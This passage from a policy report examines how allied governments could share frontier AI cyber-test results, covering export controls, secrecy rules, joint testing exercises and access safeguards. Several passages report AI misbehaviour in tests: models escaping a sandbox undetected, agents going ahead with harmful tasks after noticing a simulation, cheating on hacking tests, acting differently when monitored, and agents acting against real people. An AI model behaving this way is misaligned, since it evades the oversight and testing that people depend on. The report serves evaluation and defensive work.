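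The study is four years old, and agencies may have improved their practice since. It also found an important exception in the NSA and GCHQ, which have exchanged intercepts and techniques under a standing agreement since 1946. Several veterans said they had been closer to their counterparts across the Atlantic than to other agencies at home. GCHQ might therefore get benchmark results from the NSA while civilian institutes in Tokyo or Ottawa are still waiting for a disclosure review.

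Some information needs extra scrutiny whoever receives it. In the United States, this includes information about Americans, which could cover the account records of an American who misused a model. It also includes anything a recipient could use to support lethal action, which matters most for Ukraine because a report locating Russian military hackers could help Ukrainian forces attack them. British law also limits what the British government can send abroad, even to the United States.

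Originator control still applies after a country shares a secret. If one paragraph of a joint report by AISI and CAISI drew on an American secret, Britain would need American consent before sending the report to Germany. AISI could avoid this by recording its own results in a separate document. American officials could also consent in advance by naming the countries that may receive a finding and allowing each to warn the operators of affected systems. Without permission to warn operators, a warning may go no further than a ministry, because hospital IT managers seldom have security clearances.

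### Export controls and deemed exports

Export controls can block the sharing of unclassified information. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. Releasing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. A British tester on exchange at CAISI might therefore need a licence to see controlled technology that American colleagues could see without one.

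The June directive to Anthropic applied these rules to models. According to Cyber Security News, it covered even transfers between foreign countries or within a single foreign country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls could also cover automated requests and products that have the model built in (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A foreign testing institute depends on automated requests because it uses software to run a model through long simulated attacks.

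The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two novel claims. The Commerce Department treated the model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only its weights, and it treated remote use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks that power now.

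The directive also relied on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is reasonable to worry about those services getting a model that writes exploits, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike the directive down. The department revoked it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, so the court may never have to decide whether it was lawful.

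Export law is less likely to restrict sharing technical test data than giving access to a model. The rules cover unpublished information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They therefore don't cover AISI's public scores, and they probably don't cover private scores, because nobody needs those to run the model. It is less clear whether they cover a working method for removing a model's safeguards, or the software that guides a model through a long attack. The Commerce Department's rules on hacking tools exempt disclosure of a vulnerability to the people who will fix it or coordinate the repair, so export law should rarely prevent an American company from reporting a flaw to a foreign maintainer.

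In November the department used the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to formally withdraw the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which it had never enforced. The withdrawal removed the export category written specifically for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But it did not remove the power to send another developer a letter like the one in June. The new rule limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips by requiring licences for the chips that go into data centres serving them. It therefore leaves open whether remote use of a model is itself an export.

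A licence or waiver would remove the barrier. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted named American organisations, and a similar letter could cover AISI, ENISA and other testers before the next emergency. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish the technical thresholds that concern it, which would at least let developers and allies anticipate a restriction.

The AUKUS pact of 2021 between Australia, Britain and the United States suggests how long a broader exemption might take. The three governments promised to work together on AI and cyber capabilities, but CSIS found that export rules hindered this work. The United States exempted much of its defence trade with the other two only in 2024, after Congress passed a law allowing it.

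### What the companies let governments pass on

Neither CAISI nor AISI has published its testing agreements with developers in full, so outsiders cannot tell which findings either institute may give the other. NIST announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and said that the American institute would work closely with the British one on feedback to the companies. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements. If the new ones don't mention foreign partners, American officials have good reason to share nothing confidential, because disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority is a federal crime. A clause stating which institutes may receive which kinds of findings would give officials the company's consent to share them.

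Companies have reasons to keep that clause narrow. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. A rival that learned how Anthropic had trained a model to find flaws might copy the method. Sending the details to fifteen governments would let many more officials see them, including some who regulate the company or may later work for a competitor.

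OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes trusted channels between democracies, and legal certainty for developers that share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. The company wants to keep trade secrets out of the reports it publishes. It also argues that developers should stay free to give models to other trusted testers before or alongside CAISI's review, so that no single institution becomes the gatekeeper. OpenAI published these proposals on 2 June, more than three months before the press revealed that the White House had asked it to keep new models from AISI. Commercial secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle to British testing, at least for OpenAI's models.

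A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company may withhold from a report it has agreed to. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but kept the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

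METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could hardly describe some items without revealing them. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. An allied government reading the public version would therefore have to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most.

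In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the company's risk report. A government with only the public version could not have checked which of them was right.

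The terms were weaker for Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its pre-release assessment, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR had ten working days to use the model, and based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire.

These assessments were about research, so their evidence was unusually close to the secrets a competitor would want. A hacking test can reveal much less about how a company trains its models, because AISI can describe how far a model got through a simulated network without knowing how it was trained. Companies therefore have a weaker case for redacting cyber results. A contract could let them remove details of training and computing power but not the tasks the model completed.

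The companies promise governments little in their published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. In 2025 Anthropic committed to notifying a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information with appropriate authorities in some cases. Neither framework gave any particular ally a right to information.

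Other promises in these documents are also hard to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, but a company that adopted its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which may discourage lawyers from writing firmer promises.

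### European confidentiality and the fear of enforcement

Under the AI Act, European Commission officials must protect any trade secrets, source code and information affecting national security that a developer gives them. They may ask only for information they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties stop the Commission's AI Office from simply forwarding a developer's confidential test report to London, Tokyo or Kyiv.

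The Act makes an exception that lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. But the bodies with the most use for the information, AISI, CAISI and CERT-UA, are not regulators and may not qualify. The Commission could try to interpret "regulatory authorities" broadly, or send the information to a foreign regulator that was free to consult its own country's testers. It could also write a summary without the confidential details, much like an American tearline.

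Developers have a different worry about the AI Office, which can also fine them. If Anthropic reported a serious jailbreak to help Europeans defend themselves, the office could use the report as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to report only what the law requires. The company might be more open with ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, but only if it trusted ENISA not to pass the report to the AI Office.

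The Commission could promise not to use a voluntary security report as evidence against the company that sent it, so that a developer would be no worse off for giving a warning. The promise need not shield the underlying conduct, because the AI Office could still demand documents or test the model itself. It would have to exclude serious incidents that developers must report anyway, or companies could use a voluntary report to escape a penalty.

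### The American law on sharing threat information

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical evidence of attacks, which can include details of vulnerabilities, with each other or the federal government. The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which could otherwise make competitors reluctant to take part, and largely bars regulators from using the reports in enforcement.

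These protections do not cover reports sent to a foreign government, because the Act excludes foreign powers from its definition of a recipient. An American company would be protected if it sent the same evidence to a private Ukrainian bank, but not if it sent it to CERT-UA. The exclusion also covers organisations that a foreign government directs and controls, so reports to Ukraine's state-owned grid operator may be unprotected too. The Act does not forbid the company to share with any of them. Microsoft has worked closely with Ukraine's government throughout the war, so a large company with good lawyers can evidently manage without the protections. A smaller security firm may decide that the risk of a lawsuit is too great.

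Even the domestic protections were due to expire on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend them to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that experts who spoke to Congress's audit office also want a long renewal. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he would accept a long renewal only if it included a provision on speech.

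On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would keep the government open until 19 March and briefly extend the Act. The Act has lapsed a handful of times in two years, although the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier. Until one passes, companies cannot count on protection for reports they send next spring. If they hold reports back, American agencies will have less to pass on to allies.

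### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the US government more information about frontier models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to "The strongest AI bills yet", published in early December by the AI publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

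None of those powers requires the government to share anything with an ally. It is less clear whether the bills would allow sharing, which would depend on how their confidentiality rules treated foreign governments. A regulator that could force a company to hand over its secrets would probably face stricter limits on sharing them than one that received them with the company's consent. Congress could settle the matter by adding a one-sentence provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, is already allowed to give confidential records to foreign authorities that promise to protect them.

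The MONITOR Act could also make allies wait longer if giving a model to AISI for testing counted as releasing it. An exception for testing by named allied institutes would prevent this. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would probably learn more than any outside tester, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

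### Who could remove each barrier

Only Congress can extend the 2015 Act's legal shield to reports that companies send to allied governments. Congress would probably also have to authorise any new regulator to share information it obtained by compulsion. Allies would also need legislation for lasting protection against another sudden cutoff, such as a law requiring the Commerce Department to give notice before it stops an allied institute from using a model. Officials could promise such notice without a law, but their successors could withdraw the promise.

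The administration could deal with most of the secrecy rules without a vote in Congress. It could write a faster disclosure procedure for named allies, tell agencies to prepare a releasable version of each test result from the start, and consent in advance to defensive uses. The Commerce Department could issue a standing export waiver for allied testers. Under the existing AI Act, the European Commission could negotiate confidentiality agreements and explain how it would treat voluntary security reports.

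Contracts could change sooner still. Developers could let CAISI and AISI exchange findings, limit redaction, and send AISI the jailbreak warnings that Anthropic already promises to Washington. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of getting developers to protect their models from theft, rated voluntary cooperation lowest for both security and likely compliance, because it reaches only the firms that choose to take part. A sharing clause would likewise cover only the firms that agreed to it, and an order from the Commerce Department would override it, as it would any contract.

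## Can one government rely on another's test results?

Even if laws and contracts allowed CAISI to send its latest score to the Canadian government, Canada might not be able to use it. Suppose CAISI reports that a model succeeded in 60% of its hacking tests. That figure depends on which tasks the testers chose, how they prompted the model, what tools and how much computing power they gave it, how many attempts they allowed, whether its safeguards were on, and which version of the model they tested.

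The choice of tasks can affect test results more than anything else. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which one model solved 67.5% of Intercode, a public set of hacking challenges, but only 10.5% of Cybench, a harder set. Computing power matters too. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI showed that raising the usual limits on it changes even how fast the best models seem to be improving. A model's version can also change while its name stays the same, as happened with Mythos Preview between AISI's April and May tests.

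Testers also have to decide which runs to count. In a test that AISI published in December, models tried to break out of a weakly protected sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time. The 45% figure is a better guide to what the model can do when it tries, while the 16% figure is a better guide to how often it escaped undetected in the test. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off, so neither figure describes the product that customers use.

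### What has to come with the score

Two institutes don't always need to use the same prompts. *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in Seoul, recommends that testers always grade answers by the same criteria. But it lets them adapt their prompts when they want to find the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another. They should then record each change and how it affected the results.

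ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department, sets out what testers should disclose. Combined with the lessons of the joint exercises, it suggests that a score should come with the following:

| What the testers report | What a recipient could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the test and the kind of user it imitates | Taking what an expert attacker could do as a forecast of ordinary crime |
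| The exact model version, its settings and which safeguards were on | Applying the result to a product that behaves differently |
| The prompts, the tools and any software that guides the model | Mistaking a poor set-up for a weak model |
| The limits on attempts, time and tokens | Mistaking a small budget for the limit of the model's ability |
| How they graded answers, and how often people checked an automated grader | Counting a partial or accidental success as a real one |
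| The number of tasks, the margin of error and any runs they left out | Treating luck as a difference between models |
| Known faults in the tasks, and the testers' ties to the developer | Missing a reason to discount the result |

Little of this is secret. AISI can disclose a token limit, for example, without revealing any tasks. Transcripts would be the most useful attachment, since they record everything the model did, but they also expose the tasks and sometimes working attack methods. ISED would therefore give the public, trusted governments and the developer different amounts of detail. It suggests that testers could send even jailbreak methods securely to government institutes in the Network.

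CAISI has published a template for such reports. But the Paris Peace Forum found no agreed standard for adequate evidence in tests of AI hacking, so each recipient still has to judge for itself whether a report is good enough.

### Luck and method

Suppose two institutes each give a model 50 independent tasks. One records 30 successes (60%) and the other 36 (72%). To judge whether a gap of 12 percentage points is large, they can divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck if they kept repeating the exercise with fresh tasks:

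√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.094

The gap of 0.12 is about 1.3 standard errors. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five, so neither institute has much reason to suspect a mistake. If each institute used 500 tasks, the standard error would fall to about 0.030, and the same gap would be about 4 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

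A single score has a margin of error too. ISED calculates that a score of 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 may be no better.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. An institute that runs the same 50 tasks ten times has 500 results but only 50 tasks. If the model happens to be unusually good at those tasks, all ten rounds will overstate its ability.

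Running more tasks would show that the two institutes' results really do differ, but not why. Suppose the first institute stopped each attempt at 1 million tokens, the second allowed 10 million, and this alone explains the gap. With 5,000 tasks each, both institutes would be surer of their scores of 60% and 72%, and both would be right about their own test. The gap would remain because extra tasks reduce only the part that comes from luck, not the part that comes from method. To find the cause, the first institute could rerun some of its tasks with the 10 million token limit. If its score rose to about 72%, the difference in limits would be the likely explanation.

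### The Network's joint exercises

The International Network has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models rather than to rank them. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called this exercise a "proof-of-concept" for international testing.

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every other member except the United States took part. The same nine members ran the third exercise, the largest so far, in 2025, using the American centre's version of Cybench.

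Half of the third exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of personal information. Singapore ran two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The models worked as agents, using simulated tools to carry out each task, and passed if they acted safely. People and two other AI models graded them.

Seah and colleagues report that the AI graders disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. If an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it, but some AI graders passed it. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Even the baseline varied between chapters of the report. Canada's chapter gives one model's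 overall pass rate in English as 57.1%, and France's gives 60%, a difference of four or five tasks.

In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. They then varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference overall. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, though AISI's later finding about computing power suggests that this would not hold for today's models. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's. The detailed results and the closing summary differ on which model it was, so an institute that read only the summary might adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

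The teams also found faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions told the model to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger model might have worked around such problems, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. Another country that reran the same task would have repeated the error.

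The members changed their methods as they went. After the second exercise, they added a second AI grader and kept the AI verdicts off the sheet that the human graders used. During the third, they rewrote the AI graders' instructions to define a pass as well as a failure. For later tests, they recommended trying settings on a few tasks first, putting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task is solvable.

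The Network's 2026 guidance covers only simpler automated tests, not tests of safeguards or of agents that work through many steps. Members therefore have no complete shared method for running the simulated network attacks that matter most to cyber defenders.

### Shared software and private tasks

Institutes can avoid some accidental differences by using the same software. UK AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, open source in April 2024. Inspect sends prompts to a model, gives it tools, manages long exchanges and can use another model to grade the answers. Since then, UK AISI has also released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect and other parts of its research software. Singapore has a similar program, Moonshot, which it used for its half of the third exercise, while Britain used Inspect for the other half.

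Institutes in different countries that use the same software can send each other working tests instead of descriptions. The recipient still has to choose a suitable budget and check the tasks. A bug in the software could also give every institute the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

The tasks are harder to share because they lose their value if they leak into training data. Publishers sometimes add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps others detect whether a model has trained on a test, but this does not keep the test out of the training data. ISED argues that testers must hold back a large share of their tasks because developers can use even a partial release to generate similar practice material. It considers keeping these private tests a suitable job for the Network's members.

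The developer may also see the tasks when testers run them on a model it hosts, so testing contracts should forbid developers to train on them. Instead of sharing its tasks, AISI could run them on a model at Japan's request and send back the results with a description of the tasks and a few invented examples. But Japan could not then spot a misnamed file. AISI could partly solve that problem by showing partners a random sample of its tasks after each test and then replacing those tasks.

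### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In the 2025 exercise, some agents remarked that they were in a simulation and went ahead with harmful tasks. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of its operators. In July the institute reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so some successes may not show the skill the testers meant to measure.

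Testers often rely on monitors to catch such behaviour. These are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors work were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reported that GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

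The results include a test of Mythos 5.2 before its launch, so Britain had evidently regained early access to at least one of Anthropic's strongest models by November.

The findings weaken the case for relying on any single test, especially if its result is reassuring, though tests are still useful. When a model fails a task, testers read its reasoning to learn whether it lacked the skill, misunderstood the instructions or did not really try. This is harder to determine if the model writes down less of its reasoning. A second institute is more likely to notice a problem if it uses different tasks and a different environment instead of rerunning the first test.

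### When to accept a result and when to repeat it

Under mutual recognition, governments would accept each other's results instead of running every test themselves. The strongest argument for it is that few people can do this work, and developers' time is limited too. If ten national institutes each wanted the ten working days that METR had with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would have to support them all at once or delay the launch. So far governments have promised much less. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* includes only "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate".

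Those who favour repeating tests can point to the faulty tasks in the 2025 exercise and to what happened after AISI's agents acted against real people during a test. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relied on AISI alone would have had to wait for new results of that kind. AISI also restricted the agents' internet access further, so its later scores may not be comparable with its earlier ones.

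Political pressure is another reason to repeat tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. They would help catch technical mistakes, but they work under contract to the Pentagon, so an ally worried about American political pressure would still want a foreign check. Allies also have reason to be cautious because CAISI has a duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Britain faces pressure too, since AISI needs the goodwill of developers and of Washington to keep its access. There is no public evidence that either government has altered a score.

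Governments can settle much of this dispute by looking at what a result is meant to show. One genuine success proves that a model can carry out an attack, but a failure proves much less, because the cause may be a poor prompt, a small budget, a missing file or a model that did not try. An institute in Tokyo could therefore accept a British finding that a model broke into a simulated network, provided the transcript showed that the model had not cheated. If the finding later proved exaggerated, the main consequence would be some hurried patching. The institute could also usually accept routine scores that it used only to follow progress. It could usually accept results on open models too, because it could rerun a few tasks whenever it had doubts.

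A government should be slower to accept a finding that a model cannot do something dangerous, particularly if hospitals or power companies plan to rely on it. It should also seek a second test when the government that ran the first would benefit from a particular result, such as an American finding that an American model is safe to export or that a Chinese competitor is too dangerous to use.

Safeguards also need to be tested locally. In the 2025 exercise, one model's rate of safe behaviour ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, though there was only one run in each language, so part of that range may be due to chance. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adds that a test should reflect the setting where people will use the system. A chatbot's test result in English is little guide to how the same model will behave when it handles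 patient records in Japanese.

An institute could check another's results without repeating the whole test. For example, it could rerun 50 of the original 500 tasks and add 50 of its own. The rerun would probably expose a broken test environment or a misreported setting, and the new tasks might expose faults in the original ones. However, 50 tasks are too few to detect a bias of a few percentage points.

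An institute without access to a restricted model cannot repeat another institute's tests of it. It could ask for the test transcripts, or ask CAISI and AISI to test the model separately and record their results before comparing them, so that neither could adjust its results to match the other's.

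## What a workable agreement would contain

An agreement would have to settle who hears of each finding, how soon, and what they may do with it. Otherwise, CAISI and AISI could test a model separately, compare their results and find a serious danger that a power company in Osaka or Kharkiv never hears about. Governments already have many of the parts they would need. Cyber agencies share a system for marking what recipients may pass on, Ukraine lets outsiders use secret data without taking it away, and the American and British institutes have tested models together. Researchers have also proposed safeguards for outsiders who test closed models. Nobody has yet combined these parts. The four tiers in the design that follows, and any deadline or number not credited to a source, illustrate how governments could do so.

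### Who would receive what

Zelikow and colleagues proposed sorting countries into circles. Sorting institutions instead would work better, because the same government may have both a very secure intelligence agency and a testing institute that opened last year.

| Recipients | Tests and models | Flaws and jailbreaks | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core group: institutes and cyber agencies that meet the strictest security conditions, starting with the American and British ones | Full results, samples of private tasks, and controlled access to unreleased models | Full details when they are helping to check or repair something | Everything the supplier can lawfully release |
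| Wider treaty allies: similar bodies in NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and other states with defence treaties | Results with the details needed to interpret them, and a hosted service for questioning restricted models | The product, the severity, a temporary protection and the date of the fix | Malicious files and technical traces |
| Partners for one subject: for example, CERT-UA for attacks on infrastructure | Results on that subject, and scans of the partner's own software | The same warnings as treaty allies, plus full details of flaws in its own software | Two-way exchange of files and traces within hours |
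| The public | Headline scores and methods | Details once users have had time to install the fix | General patterns and advice |

Whoever can repair a problem, whether a program's maintainer or a model's developer, would get full details regardless of tier.

Under these terms, a Russian spy in CERT-UA could learn which foreign products were awaiting a fix but not how to attack them. That would still help Russian hackers know where to look. In return, Ukrainian operators could protect themselves, and allies would get evidence of new attacks soon after they happened. The Tallinn Mechanism could fund the equipment and training CERT-UA needed. Agencies in Switzerland and India, which have no defence treaty with the United States, could join on the same terms.

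### A marking for each message

The marking system is the Traffic Light Protocol, which incident responders have used for more than twenty years. FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains the protocol and published the current version in 2022. A message marked RED is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients of an AMBER message may share it within their organisation and with its clients on a need-to-know basis, while AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing within a wider community but not in public, and CLEAR allows anyone to publish. A sender can add further limits, and a recipient who wants to share more widely than the marking allows must ask the sender.

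For a national response team, "clients" includes the organisations it protects. Warsaw could therefore pass an AMBER warning from London to a Polish waterworks without asking London again. According to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the national team should mark the copy it sends AMBER+STRICT so that the waterworks does not share it further. An agency can use an AMBER+STRICT document to protect others without showing it to them, for instance by blocking an attacker's server. But CISA counts a body as a client only if the two have a legal agreement, so an American waterworks without one could miss a warning that its Polish counterpart received.

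The Traffic Light Protocol is not legally binding and does not override secrecy laws. In *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), the Biden administration promised to follow the markings on information that people, companies and other organisations shared voluntarily, unless law or policy conflicted. The document did not mention foreign governments, so an agreement should explicitly extend the promise to them.

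A marking controls who can see a flaw, but not how they use it. An intelligence agency could comply with AMBER+STRICT and still use the flaw for spying. The agreement itself would have to limit recipients to defensive use, although allies would find breaches hard to detect.

Two of the protocol's defaults are too loose for this purpose. A GREEN message can be shared with anyone who works in cyber defence unless the sender defines the community. CISA tells listeners to treat spoken information as CLEAR if the speaker gives no marking, which would be a poor rule for hurried phone calls. An agreement could make AMBER+STRICT the default for calls.

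### Matching safeguards to access

Markings do little to protect the model itself. For that, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that drew on 39 experts, describes three levels of access. At the shallowest level, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, the tester sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may be able to train it further. The deepest level includes access to the weights and training data.

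Their Access–Risk Matrix rates different kinds of access for risks such as theft, jailbreaks and accounts that stay open after testing ends. A risk is rated high if that kind of access is the main way to cause the harm, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Sending prompts is rated high for jailbreaks but medium for theft, because a thief could train a copy on many of the model's answers. Reading the weights is rated high for theft. Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because someone could plant a hidden behaviour that affects every later user.

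The matrix also rates the risk of accidental exposure as high for test data and results. Governments therefore need secure storage and trained staff even if they share only reports rather than the model.

The proposed safeguards become stricter as access deepens. A partner who only sends prompts would need a physical security key and an account that expires automatically, and every session would be logged. Anyone working with weights would first have to pass a personal security check, then work in a sealed computing environment that prevents copying. Under the illustrative tiers, treaty allies would send prompts through a hosted service, and the core group could also see some internal data. No government would receive a copy of the weights, just as no foreign developer receives the footage in Ukraine's Avengers Labs.

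Session logs contain the tester's questions, so a developer reading Japan's logs could learn its private test tasks or which parts of its power grid Japan was worried about. But if nobody read the logs, a thief could copy the model's answers unnoticed. The developer could monitor the number and timing of requests, and open the prompts only with the tester's consent or after a suspected breach.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. Google supported the work, and the paper covers private testers, not government regulators. A government institute may guard secrets better than a small company, but foreign spies have more reason to attack it, and a developer would find it harder to sue the institute. The ratings are a reasonable starting point for negotiations, provided members revise them after real incidents.

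### Joining, warning and suspending

In June, RUSI described the standards for access as fragmented and said AI companies set them case by case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example of the danger. Without public rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Allies have the same reason to want published criteria, like those Ukraine uses for TrophyLab. The criteria could include a security inspection by two existing members, legal protection for any material the applicant receives, and a record of reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

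A member could withhold its own material from a particular recipient, since no government will promise to share all its secrets with every body that passes an inspection. But it would have to tell the recipient that it was withholding something. Otherwise, a country that heard nothing might wrongly assume it was safe.

Each member would name a duty officer and a deputy whom others could reach at any hour, and list them in a shared directory so that members could still reach the right person after someone changed jobs. Staff exchanges would also help. A British tester working at CAISI could explain an odd result in minutes, if Washington granted the necessary export waiver. The American and British institutes planned in 2024 to explore such exchanges, and an agreement could commit them to a fixed number of posts.

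The agreement should set deadlines for reporting urgent findings. Hurel and colleagues propose that testers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, but do not say how many. The agreement could allow 24 hours to tell the developer and the maintainer of any affected software, and 48 hours to warn allies. The clock would start when the tester confirmed the finding, to limit false alarms. To discourage slow confirmation, a tester that had neither confirmed nor ruled out a finding after three days would have to report it as unconfirmed.

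Developers should consent before testing starts, in a contract that lets them remove training details but not delay a warning. Washington would also have to clarify its position. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the unpublished American framework left it unclear whether developers could share models with foreign governments. The executive order may offer an opening. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. Washington could count allied institutes as researchers, though there is no sign that it does.

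The rules on suspension would matter most in a dispute. A member that suspected a leak could cut off another's access at once, but would have to give written reasons within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 14 days unless a panel drawn from three other members extended it, and warnings of imminent attacks would continue throughout. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, and possibly to give itself the power to overrule the restriction. An international panel would be much weaker. It could restore access to material from other members and publish its view of the dispute, but it could not make the United States hand over an American secret. Under these rules, the United States could still have paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, but it would have had to explain why.

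### Testing in turn or at the same time

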